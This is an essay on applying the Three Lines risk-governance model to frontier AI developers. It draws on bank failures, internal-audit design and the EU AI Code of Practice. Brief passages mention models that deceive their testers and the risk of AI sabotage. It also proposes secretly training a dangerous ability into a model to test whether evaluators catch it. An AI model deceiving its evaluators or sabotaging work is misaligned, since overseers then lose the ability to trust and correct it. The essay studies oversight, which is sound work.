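# Alternatives to the Three Lines of Defense for governing risk in AI companies

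## How the Three Lines model divides responsibility in an AI company

The Three Lines model divides responsibility for risk inside an organisation among three groups. Managers who make and sell the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge those managers. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. The model was called the Three Lines of Defense until 2020, and many people still use that name.

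Companies that develop advanced AI have the kind of problem that led banks and others to adopt the Three Lines model. A company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities such as helping people break into computer networks, adds safeguards and releases it, usually with competitors close behind. Researchers, product managers, security staff, lawyers and executives each handle part of the risk. Unless someone has settled who does what, every team may assume a danger is another team's job, or the team that spots it may lack the authority to act. Deciding who must act on a test result is an organisational question, separate from the technical question of how to test a model or make it safe, and industries from banking to spaceflight have answered it in quite different ways. The Three Lines model is the most common answer, and European rules for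 AI developers already follow it closely.

### The board, management and internal audit

The standard description of the Three Lines model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional association. In the version it published in 2020 and updated in September 2024, the board sits at the top and answers to shareholders, customers, regulators and other stakeholders. The board decides how much risk the organisation should accept in pursuit of its aims. It delegates the running of the business to management and provides the money and staff to do it.

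The first and second lines are both part of management. People in first-line roles deliver the product or service and manage the risks it brings. People in second-line roles concentrate on risk. They write policies, monitor, test controls and speak up when they think first-line staff have misjudged something. Compliance, information security and quality assurance are typical second-line work. First-line staff remain responsible for managing risk even when the second line has reviewed their work, so a product manager is still accountable for a failed launch that the compliance department had reviewed.

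Internal audit is the third line. It is a specific unit led by the chief audit executive, separate from the outside accountants who sign off the annual accounts. Internal auditors examine whether the organisation's risk management works and tell the board what they find. They provide assurance, meaning evidence-based statements that risks and controls are as management describes them.

The second line counts as part of management, even though its job is to challenge managers, because challenging them can involve taking part in their decisions. A compliance officer who persuades a product team to change its launch plan has helped make the launch decision, and cannot later judge it impartially. The IIA therefore holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. This is true even in banks, where the law may require the chief risk officer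 to report directly to the board.

Internal audit is independent of management partly because it is accountable to the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and can meet that executive without managers present. Auditors also have a right of access to any people, records and data they need. They protect their independence further by making no management decisions and giving no assurance on any activity that they run or have recently run. If the chief audit executive also takes charge of compliance, a qualified third party has to audit compliance instead. Staying out of management decisions also means that an internal auditor can report that a product launch broke the rules but cannot cancel the launch.

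The three lines are roles that may not appear on an organisation chart. All three operate at the same time, and one person can hold both first-line and second-line duties. This flexibility makes the model easy to adopt, but it also means that two companies can both claim to follow it and have little in common.

### From 2003 to the 2026 revision

The origins of the scheme are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The written record starts in 2003, when the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, noted that many firms had adopted a "three lines of defence" approach. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and critique from a seller of risk-management software, European associations of risk managers and auditors drew the scheme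 as a diagram in 2010, and the IIA adapted that diagram in January 2013. The IIA's reach made its version dominant. Bank supervisors had already become enthusiastic about the scheme after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

The 2020 revision dropped "Defense" from the model's name, on the view that organisations have to take risks as well as defend against them. It also grouped the first and second lines under management, whereas the 2013 diagram showed senior management separately.

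By then the scheme had spread widely. Schuett cites two surveys of internal auditors. In the first, from 2015, 75% of 14,518 respondents in 166 countries said that their organisation followed the scheme. In the second, of 415 audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, 88% said so, including 96% of those at financial institutions. All the respondents were auditors, who may see the three lines where their colleagues would not, so the true figures could be lower. Technology companies were the exception. Schuett found no mention of the scheme in the big ones' filings to the US securities regulator, although all of them seemed to have an internal audit unit. The smaller AI research laboratories did not appear to use it either.

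On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its 2020 paper with a Statement of Position, a formal pronouncement by its global board. The core of the model is unchanged. As *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises it for an accounting firm's clients, management still owns risk, specialists still provide support and challenge, and internal audit still gives assurance without any authority to decide. The new text says more about how the parts fit together. It addresses the board first, and it distinguishes assurance, which tests whether a control works, from advice on how the control might work better. It encourages the lines to share plans and risk information so that the board can see gaps in coverage. It also covers outsourcing and overlapping duties in more detail. The IIA (2026) restates that an audit chief who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards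 to protect the audit unit's independence.

The Statement encourages closer coordination but describes integrated assurance as "not a structural requirement", in a passage that the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) reproduces. Protecht's reviewer finds little material change since 2020 and is wary of the direction. In his reading, the Statement and a companion paper on enterprise risk management let internal audit do work that a risk department would normally do, such as helping managers identify risks, and safeguards do not remove every worry about auditors reviewing their own advice. This matters in practice for a young AI company with few risk specialists, which may well want to put one senior person in charge of both the risk team and the auditors. The IIA allows this with safeguards, but the company would then have nobody inside it who could check the risk team independently.

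### Who would fill each role at an AI developer

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford when he wrote the article, wanted to give AI companies a concrete plan for using the Three Lines model. He had found no such plan in earlier work.

In Schuett's plan, the first line starts with the manager of an AI product at a large technology company, or with the research lead, a senior scientist in charge of a project, at a research laboratory. Above them are managers of broader areas, who report up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting the top role between two executives because each would then have less responsibility. First-line staff identify risks, for instance from databases of past incidents, and estimate their likelihood and severity. They reduce these risks by training the model further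 or restricting who can use it, and they keep the board informed of the results.

A chief risk officer heads the second line and is responsible for the risk management process, while the first line still owns the risks. Lawyers and compliance staff usually belong in the second line too, but Schuett places the legal team in the first line if it is itself responsible for ensuring that the company complies, and in the second if it writes opinions that others may accept or ignore.

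He would keep the company's technical safety, ethics and policy teams out of the second line. He observes that they rarely think of risk management as their job, and says companies should "arguably avoid" giving it to them. He does not dwell on the drawback that the people who best understand a model's dangerous abilities tend to work in those teams, so a chief risk officer without them has to accept much of what the first line says without checking it.

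For the third line, Schuett wants a proper internal audit unit. Its auditors would interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, commission outside audits or hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They would also audit the company's use of the three lines. Large technology companies already have such units but use them for ordinary business risks, so they need to "bring AI to internal audit". Most research laboratories had no auditors and would have to set up internal audit from scratch. An ethics board could share the work if it were independent of management.

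### The case for the scheme, and the objections

One of Schuett's three arguments that the model would reduce harm to the public is that it helps companies find gaps in risk coverage. A risk can go uncovered because nobody has the job, because two teams each assume the other has it, or because the person responsible lacks the time or knowledge. Writing down who does what should expose some of these gaps, and internal auditors can look for the rest. Schuett answers the objection that gaps are rare and concern only minor risks by pointing to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, which contains several cases classed as moderate or severe. He thinks it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to some of them, but concedes that no public data show this. His answer is weak because counting incidents does not establish what caused them. He responds more convincingly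 to the objection that able and willing people matter more than structure. He argues that a company needs both, since good people cannot cover a risk they believe is someone else's responsibility.

Schuett's second argument is that internal auditors would discover practices that look good on paper but fail in use. For example, a company may rely on a single list of risk types and miss whatever the list omits, or adopt a rule that staff have learned to get around. AI companies can object that they already take great care when the stakes are high, with long assessments before each major release. Schuett accepts this for obvious cases but doubts it for less obvious ones. Companies can also object that some of their staff already do what auditors do. He replies that checking whether risk management works is not those people's main responsibility, and that they report to the managers whose work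 they would be checking. Schuett rates the second argument among the best reasons for adopting the Three Lines model. It is the most persuasive of the three because it identifies something that AI companies lacked when he wrote.

The third argument is that an internal audit unit gives outside directors their own source of information. These directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, yet they can replace the chief executive. Schuett thinks outside auditors would complement an internal unit rather than replace it, because they know less about the company, see it only at intervals, and may have sensitive research withheld from them. He takes more seriously the complaint from other industries that internal auditors arrive too late or side with management. He answers that this depends on how a company sets up the unit and whom it hires. He is probably right, but then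 the benefit depends on setup and hiring, which are the hardest parts to get right.

He is unimpressed by some of the other benefits supporters might claim, such as easier recruitment of risk specialists. He acknowledges that all three main arguments rest on plausibility, because he found no good study of whether the scheme works.

### Designing an internal audit unit for frontier developers

Later work has concentrated on the third line, which AI companies were most clearly missing. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe the choices that a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) would face in setting up this function. They observe that outside checks on such companies mostly concern narrow technical claims, such as whether a model can deceive its testers or whether a data centre meets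 a security standard. They see little evidence that anyone gives boards assurance about the company's controls and decisions as a whole.

The first choice is whether to audit the AI model itself or the systems around it. Auditors of the model can check whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, or whether the filters that block harmful answers hold up under attack. This examines the source of the risk directly, but it needs scarce experts, interferes most with releases, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways round the filters. Auditors of the surrounding systems can check who has access to unreleased versions, how well the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), whether monitoring raises an alarm, and whether anyone responds. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work, but they will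 not learn from it how dangerous the model is.

Auditors can also examine governance, meaning who decides on a release, what information they have, and whether anyone can override the rules. These audits are cheap, and their findings stay valid for a long time because decision rights change slowly. But they can miss failing controls at a company whose procedures look sound on paper. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies but had left known security holes unpatched. They regard a combination of all these audits as the most robust option, but also among the most expensive.

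Staffing internal audit involves a similar trade-off. Employees know the company and can keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An external firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows the company less well and has to be given sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture, with an internal audit chief who owns the plan and brings in specialists as needed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced unit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank has nothing quite like model weights to protect while it tries different arrangements.

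Security and assurance conflict most over how much auditors can see. Auditors might see only policies and organisation charts. With more access, they might also see internal reports and the designs of controls, interview staff and read incident records, or examine test results, logs and code. Deeper access makes their conclusions more valuable but also exposes more information that could leak. The paper considers remedies such as tiers of access, secure "clean rooms" where auditors can inspect material without removing it, and limits on how long and how much they can look. A company can also withhold the most sensitive evidence from outside specialists. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the underlying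 evidence directly.

The timing of audits may be the most difficult issue. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major AI model came out roughly every 110 days, which would mean three releases between annual audits. Quarterly audits would exhaust the staff being audited. Automated checks could run continuously but would be expensive to set up. Rapid reviews can address unexpected issues, providing limited assurance within six to eight weeks. These judgements are based on reasoning and on practice in other industries, and it is not yet known how the options would perform inside an AI developer.

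### The European Code of Practice

A version of the scheme has entered European regulation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the allocation of responsibility. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, for owning it, for support and monitoring, and for assurance. These roles clearly correspond to the Three Lines model, although the phrase "three lines" does not appear in the commitment.

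| Role | Three Lines model | AI company in Schuett's plan | EU Code, Commitment 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the appetite for risk and oversees management | Board of directors, with audit and risk committees | Oversight: a board committee, or a suitable independent body |
| First line | Delivers the product and manages its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to one senior executive | Ownership: executives such as the head of research or head of product |
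| Second line | Advises, monitors and challenges | Chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff | Support and monitoring: an executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Third line | Gives the board independent assurance | Internal audit unit | Assurance: a chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee |

The Code separates the first and second lines more strictly than the IIA does. The IIA lets one person do both jobs, but under the Code the executive in charge of support and monitoring should have no responsibility for research or product development. The Code also assigns risk assessments to that executive's side, whereas Schuett would leave them largely to the first line. The Code is looser than the IIA about internal audit, listing an audit unit or an equivalent among the bodies that may take on responsibilities "if available". Signatories must also give the people responsible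 adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is a sensible addition because safety tests may compete with training runs for the same chips.

All these details describe a safe harbour, so a signatory that follows them is presumed to have met the measure. A company with an unusual structure can try to show that its responsibilities are clear in some other way. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as making a single board member responsible for oversight.

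The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The Commission can demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission has said that for signatories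 it will focus on whether they follow the Code.

No AI company is legally required to adopt the three lines as such, but a regulator can now ask the companies that have signed how they divide responsibility. That regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) lists model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release as subjects of the safety requests, but not internal responsibility.

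### A release in 14 days

A hypothetical case illustrates what the Three Lines model does and where it stops. An AI company plans to release a new model in 14 days. Its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that exceeds a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance. The company's evaluators estimate a 30% chance that the new model exceeds the threshold. A decisive test would take six weeks, delaying the release by four weeks. At $50 million a week, the delay would cost $200 million.

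Is that worth paying? Let *H* be the expected harm from releasing the model with ordinary safeguards if it does exceed the threshold, and suppose that the test is accurate and that acting on its result would prevent the harm. Waiting then makes sense if

0.3 × *H* > $200 million, or *H* > about $667 million.

A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster gives an *H* of $1 billion, which favours waiting. A 0.5% chance gives $500 million, which favours release. The answer also depends on whose losses count, since a company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would, on its own account, wait only if *H* reached about $6.7 billion. In seven cases out of ten, the test would show that the model was under the threshold, and whoever ordered the delay would seem to have wasted $200 million. An executive responsible for the launch therefore has an incentive to judge the risk optimistically.

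Any way of allocating responsibility has to specify who finds out about such a case, who decides what to do, who can stop the release against management's wishes, and who is accountable afterwards.

Under the Three Lines model, the evaluators learn of the 30% estimate first, and who hears next depends on whom they report to. If they report to the head of research, they are in the first line, and the chief risk officer hears of the estimate only if somebody passes it on or the risk staff ask. If they report to the chief risk officer, as the European Code would suggest, the second line knows at once. Even then, the board may not know, because the IIA permits but does not require a direct line from the chief risk officer to the board. Internal audit is likely to come last, since even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and the company has two. An audit of the release process some months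 earlier would have been more useful, because it could have shown the board whether estimates like this one reach the people who need them.

Management makes the decision, and the executive responsible for the product owns the risk. With $200 million at stake, the chief executive will almost certainly take part. The chief risk officer can argue for the test. The board's stated risk appetite should limit the choice if it is precise enough to apply. If the board says only that the company accepts low risks, managers will not know what to do about a 30% chance of crossing a threshold.

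If management wants to go ahead, only the board can stop it. Internal auditors deliberately have no such power. The chief risk officer can object and go to the directors, but is part of management, and the chief executive can overrule the objection. The model allows a company to give the chief risk officer a veto but doesn't require it. The board can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, but only if it hears of the estimate in time. Within the 14 days, its part-time directors would also have to understand the estimate and agree to override the people who run the company.

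Afterwards, the product executive answers to the chief executive, the chief executive to the board, and the board to the company's stakeholders. Internal auditors can reconstruct what happened and report on it. The scheme sets no penalty for anyone in these roles. In Europe, a signatory of the Code would also have to send the AI Office an initial report on a serious incident. If someone had died, the report would be due within ten days of the company learning that its model was involved. The Commission could fine the company up to 3% of turnover. That maximum would exceed the $200 million saved by not waiting only if the company took in more than about $6.7 billion a year. The company would pay the fine, and the executive who chose to release might lose no money.

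## What happened to the three lines in banks

Banks have far more experience with the Three Lines model than AI companies do, and investigators have described several of the banks' failures in detail. UBS before its mortgage losses of 2007, Société Générale in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 all had business managers, risk staff and internal auditors, but these three lines failed in different ways at each bank.

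### UBS: a risk that dropped out of the reports

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely on securities tied to American home loans. The biggest loss came from securities that its staff considered almost riskless. UBS packaged mortgage debt and sold it in slices, with losses falling on the lowest slices first. The top slice carried the best credit rating, AAA, but paid so little interest that few investors wanted it, so UBS kept it. The bank held about $50 billion of these top slices when the crisis began, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

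The first line had good commercial reasons to keep the securities. The board had set ambitious profit targets and wanted the investment bank to overtake its rivals. UBS also lent to its own trading desks so cheaply that even low-yielding securities made money. Some competitors began to cut back in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS kept adding to its holdings until the middle of 2007.

Senior managers could not see the total because the risk reports showed only net positions. Once a desk bought protection against losses on a security, the reports left that security out, even if the protection covered only losses of up to 2–4% of its value. A $1 billion holding protected against the first $40 million of losses could therefore appear as no exposure, although UBS would bear any further losses, up to $960 million.

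The second line, risk control, could have caught this but made the same assumption as the traders. Its staff relied too heavily on the AAA rating, although in a falling market losses can quickly wipe out the lower slices and reach the top one. The bank's loss models, stress tests and reports to executives rested on the same assumption, and no later check exposed it. The commission found no evidence that risk staff had seen the danger and kept quiet. The traders pressed them daily to decide fast, and they tended to do their reviews as quickly and sparingly as they could. AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008) reports that UBS told shareholders risk control had not sufficiently challenged the desk even as its holdings grew.

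Accounts of the third line differ. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, a paper for an institute that supports bank supervisors, write that internal auditors reviewed the critical mortgage desk and found weak controls, but took several months to finish their report. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the auditors had repeatedly criticised the investment bank's computer systems and approval procedures, but that none of their many reviews before the crisis warned of the risks in subprime securities. Both accounts can be true, since an auditor can find that a desk has poor controls without noticing that its holdings are dangerous. If so, finishing the report sooner would have helped less than Arndorfer and Minto imply.

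While explaining losses at an in-house fund business, the auditors once told a risk committee that AAA mortgage securities were more fragile than other AAA debt. The committee asked for a thorough review of the investment bank's positions but received the results only after the crisis had begun.

### Société Générale: 74 alerts and a trader's answers

Jérôme Kerviel worked at the French bank Société Générale, on a desk that was supposed to take very little market risk. From 2005 he placed unauthorised bets on share prices and hid them behind fictitious trades in the opposite direction. By 18 January 2008 he had bet €49 billion on rising share indexes. The bank discovered the position that weekend and sold it over three days, losing €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting profits he had concealed in 2007.

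First-line supervision of Kerviel was weak throughout and for a while absent. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, records that his immediate manager resigned in January 2007 and that nobody replaced him until April. In March, Kerviel validated the earnings of his own main trading account. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but Kerviel's fictitious trades kept it there, and the manager did not consult the trade records that would have exposed them.

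The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades from control staff in other departments, 39 of them directly related to the fraud. The staff almost always followed their procedures, which required them to clear up discrepancies but not to verify the trader's explanations. Kerviel would clear a discrepancy by cancelling or changing the suspicious trade, and seven times he produced a forged e-mail. In early January 2008 a member of the trading division's support team asked him about eight very large trades. She later admitted that she did not understand his reply, but the alert closed when he cancelled the trades.

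The same eight trades led to his discovery because accountants calculating the bank's capital requirements had received the data on them before he cancelled them. The accountants kept asking questions, and the bank contacted the firm he had named as the other party. The firm's records exposed him after more than a year of internal questions had failed to do so.

Arndorfer and Minto treat these control departments as the second line, whereas the bank's inspectors describe some of the same checks as first-level controls. On either reading, the staff who did the checks were poorly placed to challenge a trader. PwC (2008), which the bank's directors hired to review its controls, concluded that the support and control teams lacked seniority and had too few people for the volume of trading. PwC also reported that the internal inspectors, who did the work of a third line, had already identified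 some of the weaknesses that Kerviel exploited, but the bank had been slow to fix them. PwC relied on the inspectors' findings and did not investigate the fraud itself, so much of this evidence comes from a department that had an interest in defending its own record.

### Silicon Valley Bank: lines with pieces missing

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The bank's leaders had failed to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risk (the danger of running short of cash), the board had not held them to account, and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

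The supervisors had seen much of the problem. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's banking regulator wrote to the board about faults in all three lines. Business-line committees took most risk decisions, and the second line had no clear way to challenge them. The risk committees could only advise. Internal audit had left the second line out of its plans for 2020 and 2021 despite signs that the second line was weak. The board's risk committee had never met the chief risk officer in private session, and directors relied heavily on the chief executive to assess the chief risk officer and the chief auditor. This reliance took away much of the independence that the Three Lines model gives an auditor, because the chief executive was assessing someone whose job was to scrutinize the chief executive's own management.

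The second line then had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). The Federal Reserve counted 31 supervisory findings still open at the bank at the end of that year. Two of them, from November 2021, concerned the bank's plan for improving liquidity management and the weak oversight of liquidity by risk staff and auditors.

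### Which criticisms apply to AI companies

Arndorfer and Minto identified four weaknesses from the earlier scandals and proposed in response that outside auditors and regulators form a fourth line. The first weakness is that banks have mostly paid first-line staff for making money, even though those staff are also responsible for controlling risk. Kerviel received a €60,000 bonus for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying them only to people who have met a control objective.

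This weakness carries over to AI companies, and the remedy may work less well there. Many of their employees hold shares, which gain value when a launch succeeds, regardless of the bonus rules. Risk staff and auditors may hold them too. Shares give people a reason to avoid disasters that would ruin the company, but much less reason to avoid harm to outsiders. As in the release example, a company that counts only its own losses has far less reason to delay a release.

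Arndorfer and Minto's next concern is independence. A risk department may report to the board on paper but deal with senior managers every day, and over time its staff may come to see risks as the business does. At Société Générale, the assistant who recorded Kerviel's trades belonged to a division outside the trading hierarchy, but still entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. When the control staff asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged. Evaluators at an AI company also work closely with the researchers, whose help they need to test an unreleased model. If the evaluators moved to the chief risk officer's department, they would report to someone else but still depend on the researchers.

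Lack of expertise is probably the most serious of the four problems for AI companies. Arndorfer and Minto observe that first-line jobs in banks pay better and attract more senior people, so the second line may be unable to challenge a complex model or value an obscure security. The imbalance is worse in AI companies, because few people anywhere know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and most of them want to do research. Schuett's plan to keep the technical safety teams out of the second line would worsen it further. A chief risk officer who cannot tell whether a test was sound is much like the employee who did not understand Kerviel's answer.

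The last of the four is about internal auditors. They decide what to audit by ranking the organisation's risks, usually once a year. If they rank the risks badly, they audit the wrong things, as Silicon Valley Bank's auditors did two years in a row. Bank auditors can draw on a long history of defaults and frauds, but an AI company's auditors have little comparable history and may have to start from the developers' own list of dangerous abilities. If they do, they will tend to miss whatever the developers missed.

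Other critics object to having several lines at all. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who studied the model's use in finance, as saying that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards similarly found in 2013 that the model had blurred responsibility and given banks a misplaced sense of security. It wanted named senior managers to be held personally accountable for failures. The UBS case supports the finding about false security, because the people who built up the dangerous positions trusted the bank's risk controls to protect it.

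Credit Suisse is a good example of diffuse responsibility. When its client Archegos, an investment firm, defaulted in 2021, at least half a dozen of the bank's units had the job of watching for that kind of risk. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists them and quotes the bank's outside lawyers, who found that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". An AI company may likewise have a safety team, a security team, a policy team and a release committee that all see a worrying test result. Naming one risk owner, as the Three Lines model already recommends, only partly solves this, because the owner can still take comfort from knowing that others will check.

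The complaint about cost is weaker. Zhivitskaya argued in 2015 that extra layers slow an organisation down, but Société Générale got into trouble partly because it had spent too little on them. For an AI company that loses $50 million for each week of delay, a risk department's salaries are a minor expense. The main cost is the delay itself, which any scheme able to stop a release will cause.

Zhivitskaya also pointed out that second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This can happen without deceit, as it did at UBS, where the traders believed the net figures they were sending. In an AI company, the people who run the tests also choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which results to put in the summary, so everyone further up may be relying on a few choices they know nothing about.

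### The arithmetic of dependent checks

Shared information matters so much because the case for several lines depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose that each of three lines misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the three lines rely on the same information, so that they either all catch the fault or all miss it. The probability that it gets through becomes

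0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%.

That is thirteen times as high, even though no line has become worse at its job. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth checker who is as good as the others and relies on the same information as often as they do.

| Share of cases in which all rely on the same information | Three lines all miss | Four lines all miss |
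|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Adding a fourth line cuts the failure rate by four-fifths if the lines are independent, but barely reduces it if they rely on the same information half the time. In that case, the company would gain much more by halving the overlap to a quarter of cases, where three lines would miss 5.6% of faults.

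*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about technical methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincided. The same mathematics applies to departments.

In the release example, the chief risk officer, the executives and the board would all start from the evaluators' 30% estimate. If the evaluators had failed to draw out everything the model could do, the true chance that it was over the threshold might be much higher, and the three rounds of review would not correct the error. A second team testing the model with different methods would help more than another committee reading the first team's report. Société Générale could check Kerviel's story with another firm, but no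 outsider already has a record of what an unreleased model can do, so an AI company has to pay for a second set of tests.

The calculation covers only faults that nobody notices. Société Générale's staff noticed something wrong dozens of times, and Silicon Valley Bank's directors had received written criticisms from the bank's supervisors. Independent information would not have been enough at either bank without someone willing and able to act on it.

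### Evidence on whether the model works

Case studies of failed banks cannot show whether the Three Lines model reduces risk, because the losses it prevented go unreported. The surveys of internal auditors show only that the model is popular, and organisations may adopt it because regulators expect them to. Power, Ashby and Palermo wrote in 2013 that the model was "not based on any clear evidence", and Schuett's 2022 literature review found only indirect support.

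Some of that support concerns internal audit alone. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed the chief audit executives of 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The comparison's strength is that it removes many differences between firms. But the sample is small, and the study measured managers' perceptions. Managers can feel safe when they are not, as UBS's did, and passing an audit may make them feel safer. Auditors also tend to pick the riskiest units, which have the most room to improve. Other studies link internal audit with stronger controls and with preventing and detecting fraud.

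The closest thing to a test of the other two lines is Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi (2022), which studied Denmark's 500 largest companies and found that those following first-line and second-line practices more closely had better financial results. The sample is much larger, but profitable companies can more easily afford risk specialists, so the causation may run the other way. Profit is also the wrong measure for an AI company whose mistakes would mostly hurt other people.

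Defenders of the model reply that the banks failed because they applied it badly. Davies and Zhivitskaya criticise the model but still regard it as the most carefully worked-out system of risk management so far. Silicon Valley Bank fits this defence well. Its supervisors complained that elements of a sound three-lines programme were missing, and its auditors ignored the second line, so its failure was hardly a test of the model. Credit Suisse made a similar claim about itself after Archegos. According to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Says Archegos Risks Not Properly Escalated*, the bank blamed its first and second lines for failing to manage and escalate the risk and maintained that its control architecture was not lacking.

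The defence is less convincing for the older cases. Société Générale's control staff mostly did what their procedures required, and UBS's risk staff appear to have believed what they reported. The model itself makes the second line part of management and gives auditors no power to stop a transaction, so these features can't be blamed on bad practice. If defenders attribute every failure to bad practice, no evidence could count against the model.

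For a fair test, researchers would have to define good practice before they knew the outcome. They could score companies on specific points, such as whether the chief risk officer meets directors alone, whether auditors examine the second line every year and how quickly managers fix what the auditors find. They could then follow the companies for several years. If companies with high scores suffered serious failures as often as the rest, the model would be at fault. If they suffered fewer, bad practice would seem the better explanation, although well-run companies probably score higher and fail less for other reasons too.

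Changes in regulation could help with that problem. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its heightened supervision of banks from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed heightened supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Comparing banks just above and below such a threshold would partly separate the effect of the rules from the effect of management quality, but heightened supervision covers much more than the three lines.

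An AI company could test its own arrangements more directly. One team could secretly train a dangerous ability into a model, hand the model to the evaluators as an ordinary release candidate, and record which line noticed, whom it told and whether anyone stopped the launch. Repeating the exercise enough times with different hidden faults would show how often the lines miss the same fault. It would also distinguish cases where nobody found the fault from cases where somebody reported it and management overruled them.

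## Outside auditors and regulators as a fourth line

Société Générale exposed Kerviel only when it contacted another firm about his trades, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had described its faults to the board ten months before it failed. People outside each bank had information that its own three lines had missed or not used. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto proposed that banks treat their outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth line of defence, with a defined place in the system of control. In 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators do part of the same job, but they have none of a bank supervisor's legal powers, and the terms they work under vary widely between companies.

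### The triangle of auditors and supervisors

Every large bank already has external auditors, who check its accounts, and a public supervisor. The four lines model adds no new bodies but changes how these two deal with the bank's internal auditors. Arndorfer and Minto draw the three as a triangle in which each shares information with the other two. A supervisor short of staff can use the external auditors' review of a bank's controls, and the supervisor can tell the external auditors about rule breaches that might affect the accounts. Internal auditors can give both a closer view of the bank. The relationship is partly hierarchical because supervisors assess whether the external audit is good enough and may set its scope and standards.

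Arndorfer and Minto want the triangle to have rules that specify which categories of information each party receives, how it obtains documents and what it must keep confidential. They warn that more disclosure can make control worse if it changes how people behave. Some countries oblige external auditors to report serious matters to the supervisor, but this works only where a legal safe harbour protects the auditors from being sued for breach of confidence. Without one, they may have to send the warning through the bank's management, or ask management and the board for permission to send it, which gives the people it concerns control over it.

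The United States had no such safe harbour when Arndorfer and Minto wrote. Instead, a bank had 15 days to tell its supervisor after its auditors notified it in writing of a violation, which would be one day too long in the release example.

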